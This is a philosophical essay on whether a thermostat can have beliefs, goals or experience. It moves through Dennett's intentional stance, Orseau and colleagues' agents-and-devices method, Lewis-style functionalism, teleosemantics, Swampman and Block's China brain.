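Dennett is more careful than McCarthy in saying what the thermostat believes. He first allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is on, but then withdraws them because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, then, the thermostat believes only that some quantity or other is too low.

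But if we give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, the ability to shop around for fuel, and the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, each addition makes the mechanism harder to use for any other job. Eventually only one interpretation is practically possible, and Dennett is then willing to say that the system has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He finds no "magic moment" at which this happens. The additions would also help with the lamp, because a system that could see people shivering would have evidence that its temperature sensor was wrong about the room.

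### Patterns that anyone could find

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs need not be convenient fictions, even if they are whatever helps us predict behaviour. He illustrates this with pictures made of dots. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, and a computer has corrupted some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the corruption is light, sending the rule for the blocks and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. If it is heavy enough, the list becomes so long that using the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description.

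Dennett thinks beliefs and desires describe behaviour economically. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which one simple rule determines whether each cell will be on or off at the next step. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict the next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method will sometimes give the wrong answer, because the program may play badly, but Dennett thinks the saving in computation is worth the errors.

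He also accepts that two people may interpret the same person differently, each predicting well on the whole, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. McCarthy doubted that this would happen with any system of practical interest. He thought that if it did, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what our acquaintances believe.

Under Dennett's standard, whether a pattern exists does not depend on us, but very many things meet the standard. We can record a thermostat's switching more briefly by stating its three beliefs and its goal, or by stating its mechanical rule, than by listing every change. Both patterns are therefore real by this standard, which gives no reason to prefer one. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes instead that a system instantiates a pattern well when a short program could compute our interpretation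 of the system. This would exclude interpretations that need a long list of special rulings, but the thermostat's three beliefs would easily qualify.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to compare the two kinds of description directly. A device hypothesis states a rule that takes the system from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis states a goal and predicts that the system will do, at least most of the time, whatever best serves it. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule to what the system does:

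P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses taken together, and D is the same for the device hypotheses. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight. In one version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its starting weight.

Take McCarthy's thermostat with a setting of 20 degrees, and suppose that we record its switch ten times, five times with the room outside the band from 19 to 21 degrees and five times with it inside. We can make up some lengths to show the arithmetic. The device hypothesis, "on below 19, off above 21, otherwise no change", takes 24 bits and predicts all ten readings, so

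D = 2^(−24)

The agent hypothesis, "keep the room within a degree of 20", takes only 21 bits. It predicts the five readings outside the band. Inside the band, on and off serve the goal equally well, so it gives each a probability of one half. This happens five times, and so

A = 2^(−21) × (1/2)^5 = 2^(−26)

The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The agent hypothesis is shorter, but it is less probable because it is vague about what happens inside the band.

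We could add a more specific agent hypothesis, "keep the room within a degree of 20 and switch as seldom as possible". If it takes 25 bits and predicts everything, A rises to 2^(−26) + 2^(−25), and the probability becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. Further readings inside the band would gradually eliminate the vague hypothesis, and the probability would settle at 1/3 however long we watched, because the two remaining hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

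This is roughly what Orseau and colleagues mean when they place the thermostat on a "knife edge". Most systems are easier to classify. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The policy network of the go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. It can play at a high level without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A system that only reacts to the current position can therefore still be classified as an agent.

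Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Lower scores mean better predictions of the moves.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
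|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Probably a device |

The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the gap of 6.85 in the second row means odds of more than 900 to 1. The triangle that headed for two balloons counts as an agent only if agents can change their minds. Otherwise its agent score is 92.14, and it counts as a device.

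The result also depends on which goals are considered. In another run the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classed it firmly as a device. An onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

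### Whether this makes minds too cheap

Many people think a theory must be wrong if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. John Searle attacked the thermostat example soon after McCarthy published it, and Chalmers has since proposed the weaker term "quasi-belief" for what behaviour alone can establish. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, observe that some versions of interpretationism might imply that even thermometers have beliefs. The usual reply, which they attribute to Dennett among others, is that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This condition excludes thermometers, but it also seems to exclude thermostats, at least for anyone who knows how they work, which is awkward for Dennett's claim that thermostats differ from us only in degree.

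List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that free will requires intentional agency, the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Dennett called anything that is usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance an intentional system "by definition". List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of intentional explanations as an indicator of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't itself the ability. He also compares agency with gravity, since physicists can explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, and this is evidence that it does.

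List then argues that we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than not doing so. He says that thermostats and chess computers fail this test because we can explain both without mentioning agency, and by some standards more simply. We can describe a chess computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed function that takes each position to the next, so ascribing choices to it would be over-interpreting it.

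This is plausible for the thermostat, where the made-up lengths gave the device hypothesis a slight advantage. It is less plausible for the chess computer. Written out as a table, the function from positions to moves would be impossibly long. The short way to state it is "play the move that scores highest", which mentions what the program is trying to maximise. List concedes in a footnote that someone could argue this does not really remove the choice. The program's code also describes it without goals and may be reasonably short, but predicting a move from it with pencil and paper would take a very long time. Whether the chess computer passes List's test may therefore depend on whether we measure the length of a description or the work of using it.

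McCarthy and List agree that nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermostat, but they draw different conclusions. McCarthy holds that an unnecessary ascription can still be correct, just as zero would be a number even if nobody had any use for arithmetic. List's distinction between agency and its indicators gives this some support. If explanatory success is only an indicator of agency, a system can lack it and still be an agent, as someone without a licence may still be able to drive. If we don't need beliefs to explain the thermostat, we have no reason to ascribe them to it, but to conclude that it has none we also need a view about what beliefs are.

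### How far agency depends on the observer

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to consider Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone. They would understand people as fully as engineers understand thermostats. If a system has beliefs only when ascribing them predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, it seems that people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

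Dennett says it would be intolerable for something to be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. In his example, the cleverer observers are Martians, who predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that a Martian who doesn't see what all these movements have in common has overlooked a real pattern.

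Dennett's argument that beliefs are real patterns is a good answer to the charge that they are imaginary. However, it relies on the generous standard, which counts a pattern as real if it simplifies description at all, and by that standard the thermostat's beliefs are real too. The stricter standard, which requires that ascribing beliefs work better than other descriptions, excludes thermostats, but which description works best depends on who is using it. It isn't clear that Dennett can offer a standard for belief that is both strict and independent of the observer.

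Ascribing beliefs is useful partly because it requires little information, and a faster computer would not remove that advantage. In another of Dennett's examples, a human and a Martian hear a woman take a telephone call. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing from physics, the Martian has to know about every vehicle that might collide with the car on the way. A Martian who had heard only the call could not do it, however fast he calculated.

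Some of the advantage does depend on computing power, though, and we can use Orseau and colleagues' method to see how much. If we ignore the time a calculation takes, we can turn any agent hypothesis into a device hypothesis by adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal. The agent hypothesis is then shorter by at most the length of that program. If we penalise slow calculations instead, agent hypotheses gain an advantage, because the method penalises the device hypothesis for running the added program but doesn't penalise the agent hypothesis for its planning. Orseau and colleagues note that nearly everything might then look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, which changes the goal's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). There is no obvious reason to exactly double the penalty, and a different penalty would change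 how systems near the boundary between agents and devices are classified.

No one living in the world they were predicting could have the Martians' full powers either. McCarthy imagined robots built out of cells in the Game of Life that know both the rule of their world and its initial state. They can simulate its history, but always more slowly than it happens. Otherwise, a robot could predict its own next action in time to do something else instead. McCarthy concluded, though he didn't claim to have proved it, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to the others. If he is right, our reliance on the intentional stance isn't just a human weakness. But his argument gives us no reason to take the stance towards thermostats, which are easy to predict without it.

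List argues that a system may count as an agent if it is too complex for us to explain in any other way, and that this could be true of an AI system if other explanations were "practically infeasible". A faster computer might make those explanations feasible, which would remove our evidence that the system is an agent but wouldn't stop it from being one.

The comparison with gravity is weaker than it looks, because Nozick's Martians would still need gravity in their equations but could predict every movement without beliefs. List therefore needs a reason to think that explanations suited to observers like us reveal what is really in the system. His reason is that they can identify what makes a difference to behaviour. Suppose a man raises his arm to vote yes. If he had not intended to vote yes, he would not have raised it, and if he had intended to in other similar circumstances, he would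 have raised it then too. The precise state of his brain is too specific to make a difference in this way, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently. These are claims about what states inside a system cause, and their truth does not depend on how fast anyone can calculate. The same is true of the claim that the thermostat with the cut wires would turn on the furnace if someone reconnected them on a cold day.

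## Beliefs and goals as internal states with a causal role

Functionalists hold that a belief is an internal state with certain causes and effects, and that a system either has such a state or lacks it, whether or not outsiders find it useful to describe the system that way. Their theory grew out of the failure of behaviourists to translate talk about mental states into talk about how people are disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but might not take an umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. What Gene does depends on both his beliefs and his desires, so a definition of either state has to mention the other.

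### Machine tables and causal roles

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that we can describe any creature with a mind by a machine table, which lists what the creature does and which state it enters next, for each state and each input. We can write out the whole table for McCarthy's on-off thermostat, set to 20 degrees:

| Present state | Below 19 degrees | 19 to 21 degrees | Above 21 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
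| Heating | Stay in Heating, furnace on | Stay in Heating, furnace on | Go to Idle, furnace off |
| Idle | Go to Heating, furnace on | Stay in Idle, furnace off | Stay in Idle, furnace off |

The middle column shows why internal states matter. At 20 degrees the furnace may be on or off, depending on which state the thermostat is already in. The table doesn't specify what the thermostat is made of, so a metal strip and an electronic sensor could both fit it.

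But each row describes a state of the whole machine. A person can believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, and can lose the desire while keeping the belief. The thermostat is in only one of its two states at a time, and neither is a belief or a desire. "Heating" can't be the belief that the room is too cold, because the thermostat can still be in that state at 20.5 degrees. Most later functionalists therefore define each mental state separately, by what it contributes.

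In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong defined a mental state as a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" and, in some cases, apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus. In *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, Stoljar summarises the theory as holding that a purpose is a mental cause that is sensitive to information, which comes fairly close to describing a set point. But *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) points out that Armstrong concentrated on perception and the will, where the mind meets the world. The core of the mind is the interaction of beliefs with desires, helped by memory. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch where it meets the world, but almost nothing between them.

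### Defining belief and desire together

If belief and desire each appear in the definition of the other, the definitions look circular. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to avoid this. He imagines a detective who explains a murder by telling a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. The story defines all three names at once, by what X, Y and Z did to each other and to the victim. If we then learn that the story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, we have to conclude that they are X, Y and Z.

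Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect what everyone knows about how mental states relate to stimuli, behaviour and each other, then replace the mental words with variables. The mental states are whatever states make the result true.

A short definition in this style might use six platitudes. Let M(p) and N(p) be two kinds of state a system can be in, each about a proposition p.

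1. Perception: if p is true and the system's senses are in a position to detect it, the system tends to enter M(p).
2. Inference: M(p) and M(if p then q) together tend to cause M(q).
3. Revision: M(q) tends to end M(p) if q makes p unlikely.
4. Need: if the system lacks something it needs, it tends to enter N(q), where q is that it gets the thing.
5. Action: N(q) and M(doing A will bring about q) together tend to make the system do A, unless a stronger N-state opposes it.
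6. Satisfaction: M(q) tends to stop whatever N(q) was making the system do.

If T[M, N] stands for all six together, then

(belief, desire) = the only pair (M, N) such that T[M, N]

The definition is not circular, because the words "belief" and "desire" do not appear on its right-hand side. A serious version would need many more platitudes. Lewis requires only that most of them hold, and he accepts a near fit, just as a detective who gets one time in the story wrong has still identified the murderers.

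### The thermostat, clause by clause

The obvious candidates in a thermostat are the sensor reading for M and the dial setting for N.

| Clause | What the thermostat has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The reading follows the temperature, and nothing else | Partly |
| Inference | Readings never combine to produce a further reading | No |
| Revision | A lamp beside the sensor keeps the reading high, however many people are shivering | No |
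| Need | The dial stays where someone puts it | No |
| Action | A low reading turns on the heat, but no state concerns what the heat will do | Partly |
| Satisfaction | The heat goes off once the reading is high enough | Yes |

A wiring mistake can show what is missing under "Action". Suppose an installer accidentally connects the thermostat to a cooling unit. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooling, which makes the room colder, so the cooling stays on. A person who wanted to be warm would soon stop using the machine because she would no longer believe it was helping. The thermostat has no such belief to lose, since its wiring has the role that a belief about means has in a person.

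The thermostat's reading and setting combine somewhat as beliefs and desires do. A reading of 18 turns on the heat if the dial is at 20 but not if it is at 16, so the effect of the reading depends on the goal. But the thermostat has only one reading and one goal at a time, and it can only switch the heat on or off. Someone who believes that the kitchen is cold can light the stove, fetch a jumper, warn a guest or leave the butter out of the fridge, depending on what else she believes and wants.

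We also need the Perception clause to tell the belief from the goal. The proportional heater's output depends on the set point minus the reading, so raising the dial by two degrees has exactly the same effect on the heater as cooling the sensor by two degrees. We therefore can't distinguish the two states by their effects alone, but we can by their causes, because only the reading changes with the room's temperature.

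The thermostat fully meets one of the six clauses and partly meets two more, so by this definition it has neither beliefs nor desires. It would nearly fit a shorter list containing only Perception, Action and Satisfaction. But leaving out inference and revision would be hard to justify, since a person who drew no conclusions from a supposed belief and kept it whatever happened would hardly count as believing it. Whichever list we use, the verdict doesn't depend on the observer, so even Nozick's Martians would find the same states missing.

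In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett reaches a similar conclusion by looking at mechanisms. He argues that when a single mechanism explains everything a system does, as it does for the thermostat, an account in terms of beliefs and goals is false. McCarthy thought it was only unnecessary. An animal looking for food runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many different sights and smells, and no single mechanism covers these cases and no others. We can group them only by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it.

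Christopher Peacocke objected that, by Bennett's test, an animal with only one way of catching flies would have no real intention of catching them. Bennett accepts this if the movement always follows the same kind of stimulus, but an animal that makes the movement in response to a wide variety of clues passes his test. His condition is a matter of degree and depends on how many mechanisms there are, not how many we have discovered.

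### How much information a sensor carries

The six clauses refer to a proposition p but don't explain what makes a state about p rather than something else. The natural suggestion is that the thermostat's reading is about the temperature because it carries information about it. Communication theory measures information by how much a signal reduces uncertainty. A fair die has six equally likely results, so learning how it landed provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits.

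If a room is cold half the time, our uncertainty about whether it is cold is 1 bit. If a sensor with two states, "cold" and "warm", is never wrong, reading it removes all of that uncertainty, so the sensor carries 1 bit of information about the room.

Now suppose that the sensor is right 90% of the time, whether the room is cold or warm. When it reads "cold", the probability that the room is cold is 0.9, and the uncertainty that remains is

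−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The same holds when it reads "warm". The sensor therefore carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53, bits of information. Because it is wrong one time in ten, it carries nearly half a bit less than a perfect sensor would. A sensor that was right only half the time would carry none.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that these figures are averages and do not specify what a particular signal conveys. On his definition, a signal carries the information that the room is cold only if the probability that the room is cold is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. The 90% sensor thus carries half a bit on average but never carries the information that the room is cold.

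Dretske has an argument for requiring a probability of 1, though the requirement seems too strict. He thinks that a perfect copy of a signal should lose nothing, so if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose we require a probability of only 0.9, our sensor is right about the room 90% of the time, and a display in the hall copies the sensor correctly 90% of the time. The display then carries information about the sensor, and the sensor about the room. But the display is right about the room only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so it doesn't carry information about the room. Any threshold below 1 has this problem.

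No real instrument is certain to be right. Dretske replies that we always judge an instrument against background conditions that we treat as fixed, such as that its spring has not gone soft. He admits that the choice of these conditions is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

### Why correlation leaves no room for mistakes

Carrying information is not enough for having a belief, because beliefs can be false and information in this sense can't. If a lamp warms the sensor in a cold room, the sensor does not carry the information that the room is warm, because the room isn't warm.

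Relaxing the definition to require only correlation doesn't help. A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because its "warm" state is a fairly good sign of a cold room. The calculation doesn't depend on how we label the states, so we can't use it to identify either sensor's errors.

We might say instead that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this view, her state represents that a cat or a small fox is there, which is true. In the same way, a thermostat's high reading would represent that the room is warm or a lamp is nearby, so it would be true even when a lamp caused it.

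### States with a job to do

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both solve this problem by giving states functions. A damaged gland can have the function of secreting a hormone even though it no longer can. Similarly, a state may have the function of indicating something even when it fails to indicate it.

Dretske argues that learning can give a brain structure the function of carrying particular information. On his account, when we teach a child to recognise birds, some structure in the child's brain develops to carry the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that structure is active but does not carry that information, and the child has a false belief.

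*Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) describes the later version of the theory, in which the state must also control behaviour. A rat is in a box with a light and a bar, and pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on. Some state in the rat indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no connection with pressing the bar. Training makes the state a cause of pressing because it indicates that the light is on, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating this. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain what the rat does.

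Stich doubts that this identifies what the rat's state represents. The state also indicates that a switch is closed and that pressing the bar will produce food, and it isn't obvious which of these it has the function of indicating. He raises a similar doubt about a bird that learns to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies but can't tell them apart from viceroys. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's internal state indicates monarchs, and where viceroys are common, it indicates monarchs or viceroys. But if viceroys become gradually rarer from one end of a region to the other, there is no principled way to say where a bird that avoids a viceroy starts to be mistaken.

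Millikan's theory depends more on how a system uses its states. She treats a representation as something that one mechanism produces and another consumes. Selection or learning has shaped the two mechanisms to work together. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that made it successful in the past. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The calls represent leopards and eagles, respectively, because those are the dangers that make the responses appropriate.

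On Millikan's theory, a monkey's alarm call can represent leopards even if most calls are false alarms, provided that enough of them were right for the monkeys to benefit. A sensor that is 90% reliable could therefore represent a cold room, although it fails Dretske's test for carrying that information because his test requires certainty.

Philosophers who appeal to selection can still disagree about what a state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and this feeds it because many of them are insects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual state represents food. Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, since the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value. If the frog snaps at a moving pellet, it has made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

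Millikan's approach suggests that a thermostat warmed by a nearby lamp gives a false reading, because the switch can do its job of warming the room only if the reading matches the room's temperature. Dretske once proposed that a state determinately represents something at a distance only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. An ordinary thermostat can't learn, but neither can an animal whose senses are entirely innate learn new ways of detecting things, and it seems wrong to say that such an animal never misperceives anything.

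### Designed functions and natural functions

Dretske accepts that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, because a designer gave it the function of indicating the temperature. An animal's states get their functions from learning or evolution, and he and many others think this difference matters.

A theory of how one thing comes to be about another can't start from a designer's intentions, because those are already about things. This is a good reason to start with animals, which have no designer, but it doesn't show that a thermostat's bimetallic strip is any worse at representing temperature once it has a function.

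A better reason is that the designer's or user's purposes seem to determine what an artefact's states mean. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine's coin detector built to accept American quarters. Some Panamanian coins have the same size, weight and composition. If a company installs the detector in Panama to accept these coins, the state that used to mean "quarter" will mean "Panamanian coin", and American quarters will count as fakes, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. Dennett adds that if the detector had arrived there by accident, its first acceptance of a coin would have meant nothing.

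Searle takes cases like this to show that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett instead applies the same rules to people and denies that there is any deeper fact about what their states mean. Natural functions can also change. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, though their ancestors' forelimbs did. The remaining difference is that designed functions, unlike evolved ones, depend on what someone has in mind.

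Even this difference doesn't neatly separate artefacts from organisms. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training large language models satisfies the requirement that representations emerge from a process of selection. Engineers choose what to reward, but the training shapes the internal states. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, a manufactured system can have states whose functions nobody specifically intended.

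Nicholas Shea's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, allows functions that come from design, but it requires a representational system to produce its results in response to a range of different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, while one that also responds to light barely qualifies. Like the first plant, a thermostat with one sensor has too few inputs to qualify, and it would not qualify even if it had evolved.

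### A duplicate with no history

One way to test whether origin matters is to remove the history and keep everything else. Suppose that particles come together by chance on a wall to form an exact duplicate of a working thermostat, connected to the furnace. The duplicate would keep the room just as warm as the original would, and a lamp would affect both in the same way.

A Lewis-style definition classifies the states of both thermostats in the same way, because those states have the same causes and effects. If functions come from history, however, the lamp makes only the original misrepresent the room's temperature, because the duplicate's reading has no function. On Dennett's rule, the duplicate would acquire a function when the owner of the house decided to rely on it. This is a little odd, but it matters little whether a thermostat warmed by a lamp is also misrepresenting the temperature.

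In 1987, Donald Davidson described a case in which a chance collision of particles creates Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Davidson's friends can't tell the difference, and Swampman seems to make remarks about philosophy. According to the standard versions of the function theory, Swampman has no beliefs or desires.

Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion. They compare belief to kinds that biologists define by history, such as offspring. A perfect copy of someone's daughter would not be that person's child. David Papineau replies that the theory describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Others give up the historical requirement. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman would have functions from the start.

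History makes no difference to what either duplicate will do next. It does provide a standard for calling a state mistaken, but a system's present organisation can provide something similar. If a lamp beside the thermometer misled Swampman into thinking that a room was warm, he could notice the lamp, feel the air and change his mind. He would then have been wrong by his own standards. A thermostat can't check one state against another in this way, whatever its origin, and that seems a better reason to deny it beliefs than the fact that someone designed it.

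### What follows about experience

None of the six clauses mentions feeling, but Lewis intended his method to cover experiences too. He defined pain as whatever state plays the causal role of pain. Critics object that a state could play that role without feeling painful.

Dretske distinguishes experience from belief by how each carries information. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28, because she hasn't counted them. The experience contains many details, and a belief picks out one of them and discards the rest. A thermostat is similar in that the curve of its metal strip varies smoothly with the temperature, while its switch responds only to whether the strip has bent past a certain point. But Dretske used the contrast to separate seeing from believing in creatures that do both, so it gives us no reason to think that the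 strip has experiences.

Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, including plants and bacteria. Tyler Burge considers this far too generous, because saying that such simple organisms represent things does not help explain what they do. Even if Millikan is right, it doesn't follow that plants feel anything.

Dretske later tied experience more closely to function. According to the abstract of *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, he held that how an organism takes things to be depends on both its physical state and what that state has the biological function of indicating. If so, two physically identical creatures could have different experiences, and Swampman might have none. Neander and Papineau instead allow that a creature could be conscious without any real intentional states, so Swampman could feel pain but have no beliefs about it. The duplicate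 thermostat raises no such problem, because few people think the original felt anything.

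## Why functional similarity may not bring similar experience

Suppose a woman opens her radiator valve when she feels cold and closes it when she feels warm enough. If she installs a thermostat instead, the room's temperature follows much the same course. She and the thermostat both sense the temperature, have a goal, and correct departures from it. She does these things consciously, so, the argument goes, the thermostat must be conscious too. The same argument could apply to a homing torpedo or a foraging insect.

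This doesn't follow without the further premise that sensing, pursuing a goal and correcting errors are what make the woman conscious. She also has a pulse while she works the valve, but that doesn't show that a thermostat has one. Critics can reject the premise in three ways. They can deny that experience depends only on what a system's states do. They can accept that it does, but hold that a system has to resemble her in much greater detail to have experience. Or they can hold that experience consists in doing something else, such as making information available to memory and speech. Any one of these views would defeat the argument, though nobody could consistently hold all three.

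### A billion people with radios

The philosopher Ned Block doubted that any account of a state's causes and effects could capture how it feels. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) begins with a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" and "worry" with variables, as Lewis did with belief and desire, defines being in pain as being in a state that skin damage causes and that causes both the cry and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. Block points out that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" could fit this definition without being in pain.

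A functionalist would reply that the definition is too short. Block's main example therefore copies a person's entire functional organisation. It describes a body like yours with a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons control the nerves to the muscles. A crowd of little men carry out a machine table that describes you, with one man for each entry. A card on the wall shows the current state. When the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M, which is all he ever does. Together the men make the body respond to everything just as you would.

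In a second version, the people of China, then about a billion, replace the little men for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio, and satellites display the current state. A billion people would probably not be enough. If each input is a pattern of firing across just thirty sensory neurons, the table needs 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion, for a single state. But Block only needs the system to be possible in principle.

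Block thinks we have reason to doubt that this system has any experiences. If it can be in the state that functionalists identify with pain and feel nothing, then pain is not that state. He admits that such intuitions are fallible, and that a lump of grey tissue seems no better suited to having experiences than a crowd does. But we know from our own case that brains have experiences, and we don't know this about crowds. We also cannot infer that the system is in pain from its screams and winces, because the best explanation of them is that someone designed it to copy ours.

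Block thinks a system could have experiences even if it had other thinking beings inside it. He imagines tiny aliens who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. If your body gradually came to consist of these ships, your synapses would work as before, and he thinks you would go on feeling pain. The nation of China is a different case because it lacks your neurophysiology and perhaps much of your psychology.

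Block allows that a system of little men would share our beliefs, though perhaps not our experience, if every true psychological theory about us were also true of it. If remembering something means storing a sentence-like object, for example, one of the little men could store it. He illustrates the difference between belief and experience with twins, one of whom has worn colour-inverting lenses since birth. By the age of 21 they might be functionally alike, although grass looks to one twin as fire hydrants look to the other. It is hard to imagine twins having opposite beliefs without the difference ever affecting what they did. So even if we became convinced that some feedback system had beliefs and goals, Block's argument would leave its experience in doubt.

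*Function and Phenomenology* (1995) objects that Block's nation of China example begs the question. Someone who thinks experience simply is a certain kind of functional organisation will expect the nation to have experiences, however odd this sounds. The objection is fair if the example is meant to refute that view. It is less damaging to Block's more modest claim that we have no independent reason to believe the nation has experiences.

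### What zombies can establish

Zombies are the extreme hypothetical case of function without experience. *Conversations with Zombies* (Moody, 1994) holds that however detailed a functional description of thinking may be, it makes sense to suppose that something could fit it and feel nothing. Chalmers's zombies are physical duplicates of people, so they share our functional organisation in every detail.

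List argues that consciousness should not be part of the definition of an agent, and he uses the zombie to separate agency from experience. A zombie could act on its beliefs and desires, choose between alternatives and control what it did, and so meet all his conditions for free will without experiencing anything. Conversely, he suggests, a passive "experience machine" might have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. He notes that in practice humans and other complex animals may well have both agency and experience.

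If zombies are logically possible, the thermostat's sensing and correcting do not entail that it has experience. But we can infer very little from this about which systems actually have experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) draws a comparison with physics, where the fact that we can coherently imagine a world without relativity doesn't count against Einstein's theory. It could be a law of nature that anything with the right organisation has experience, even though we can imagine exceptions.

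### Shoemaker and Dennett against the separation

In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Sydney Shoemaker (1975) argued that a state that functions exactly like one with a feeling, such as pain, must have some feeling itself. Pain makes people believe that they feel a certain way, and a state with all the same causes and effects would produce this belief too. If such a state could lack any feeling, people could never tell by introspection whether they had feelings, because they would believe that they did in either case. Other people could not tell from their behaviour either. Shoemaker thought it absurd that people should be talking about something unknowable whenever they say how they feel. He allowed, however, that colours might look different to two people who were functionally alike.

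The argument assumes that we know about our feelings because they cause our beliefs about them. Chalmers thinks that we know about consciousness more directly than anything else, which suggests a different account of this knowledge. Block had already considered a related objection, that a system of little men with all of Block's beliefs would believe it had a headache whenever he did. He replied that the belief could be false. Block later wrote a further paper, and Shoemaker replied with *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*.

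Even if Shoemaker is right, his argument doesn't show that a thermostat feels anything. It applies to states that do everything pain does, including producing beliefs about how one feels, and a thermostat has no such beliefs. Someone who accepts the argument should conclude that the nation of China feels something, but can still deny that a thermostat does.

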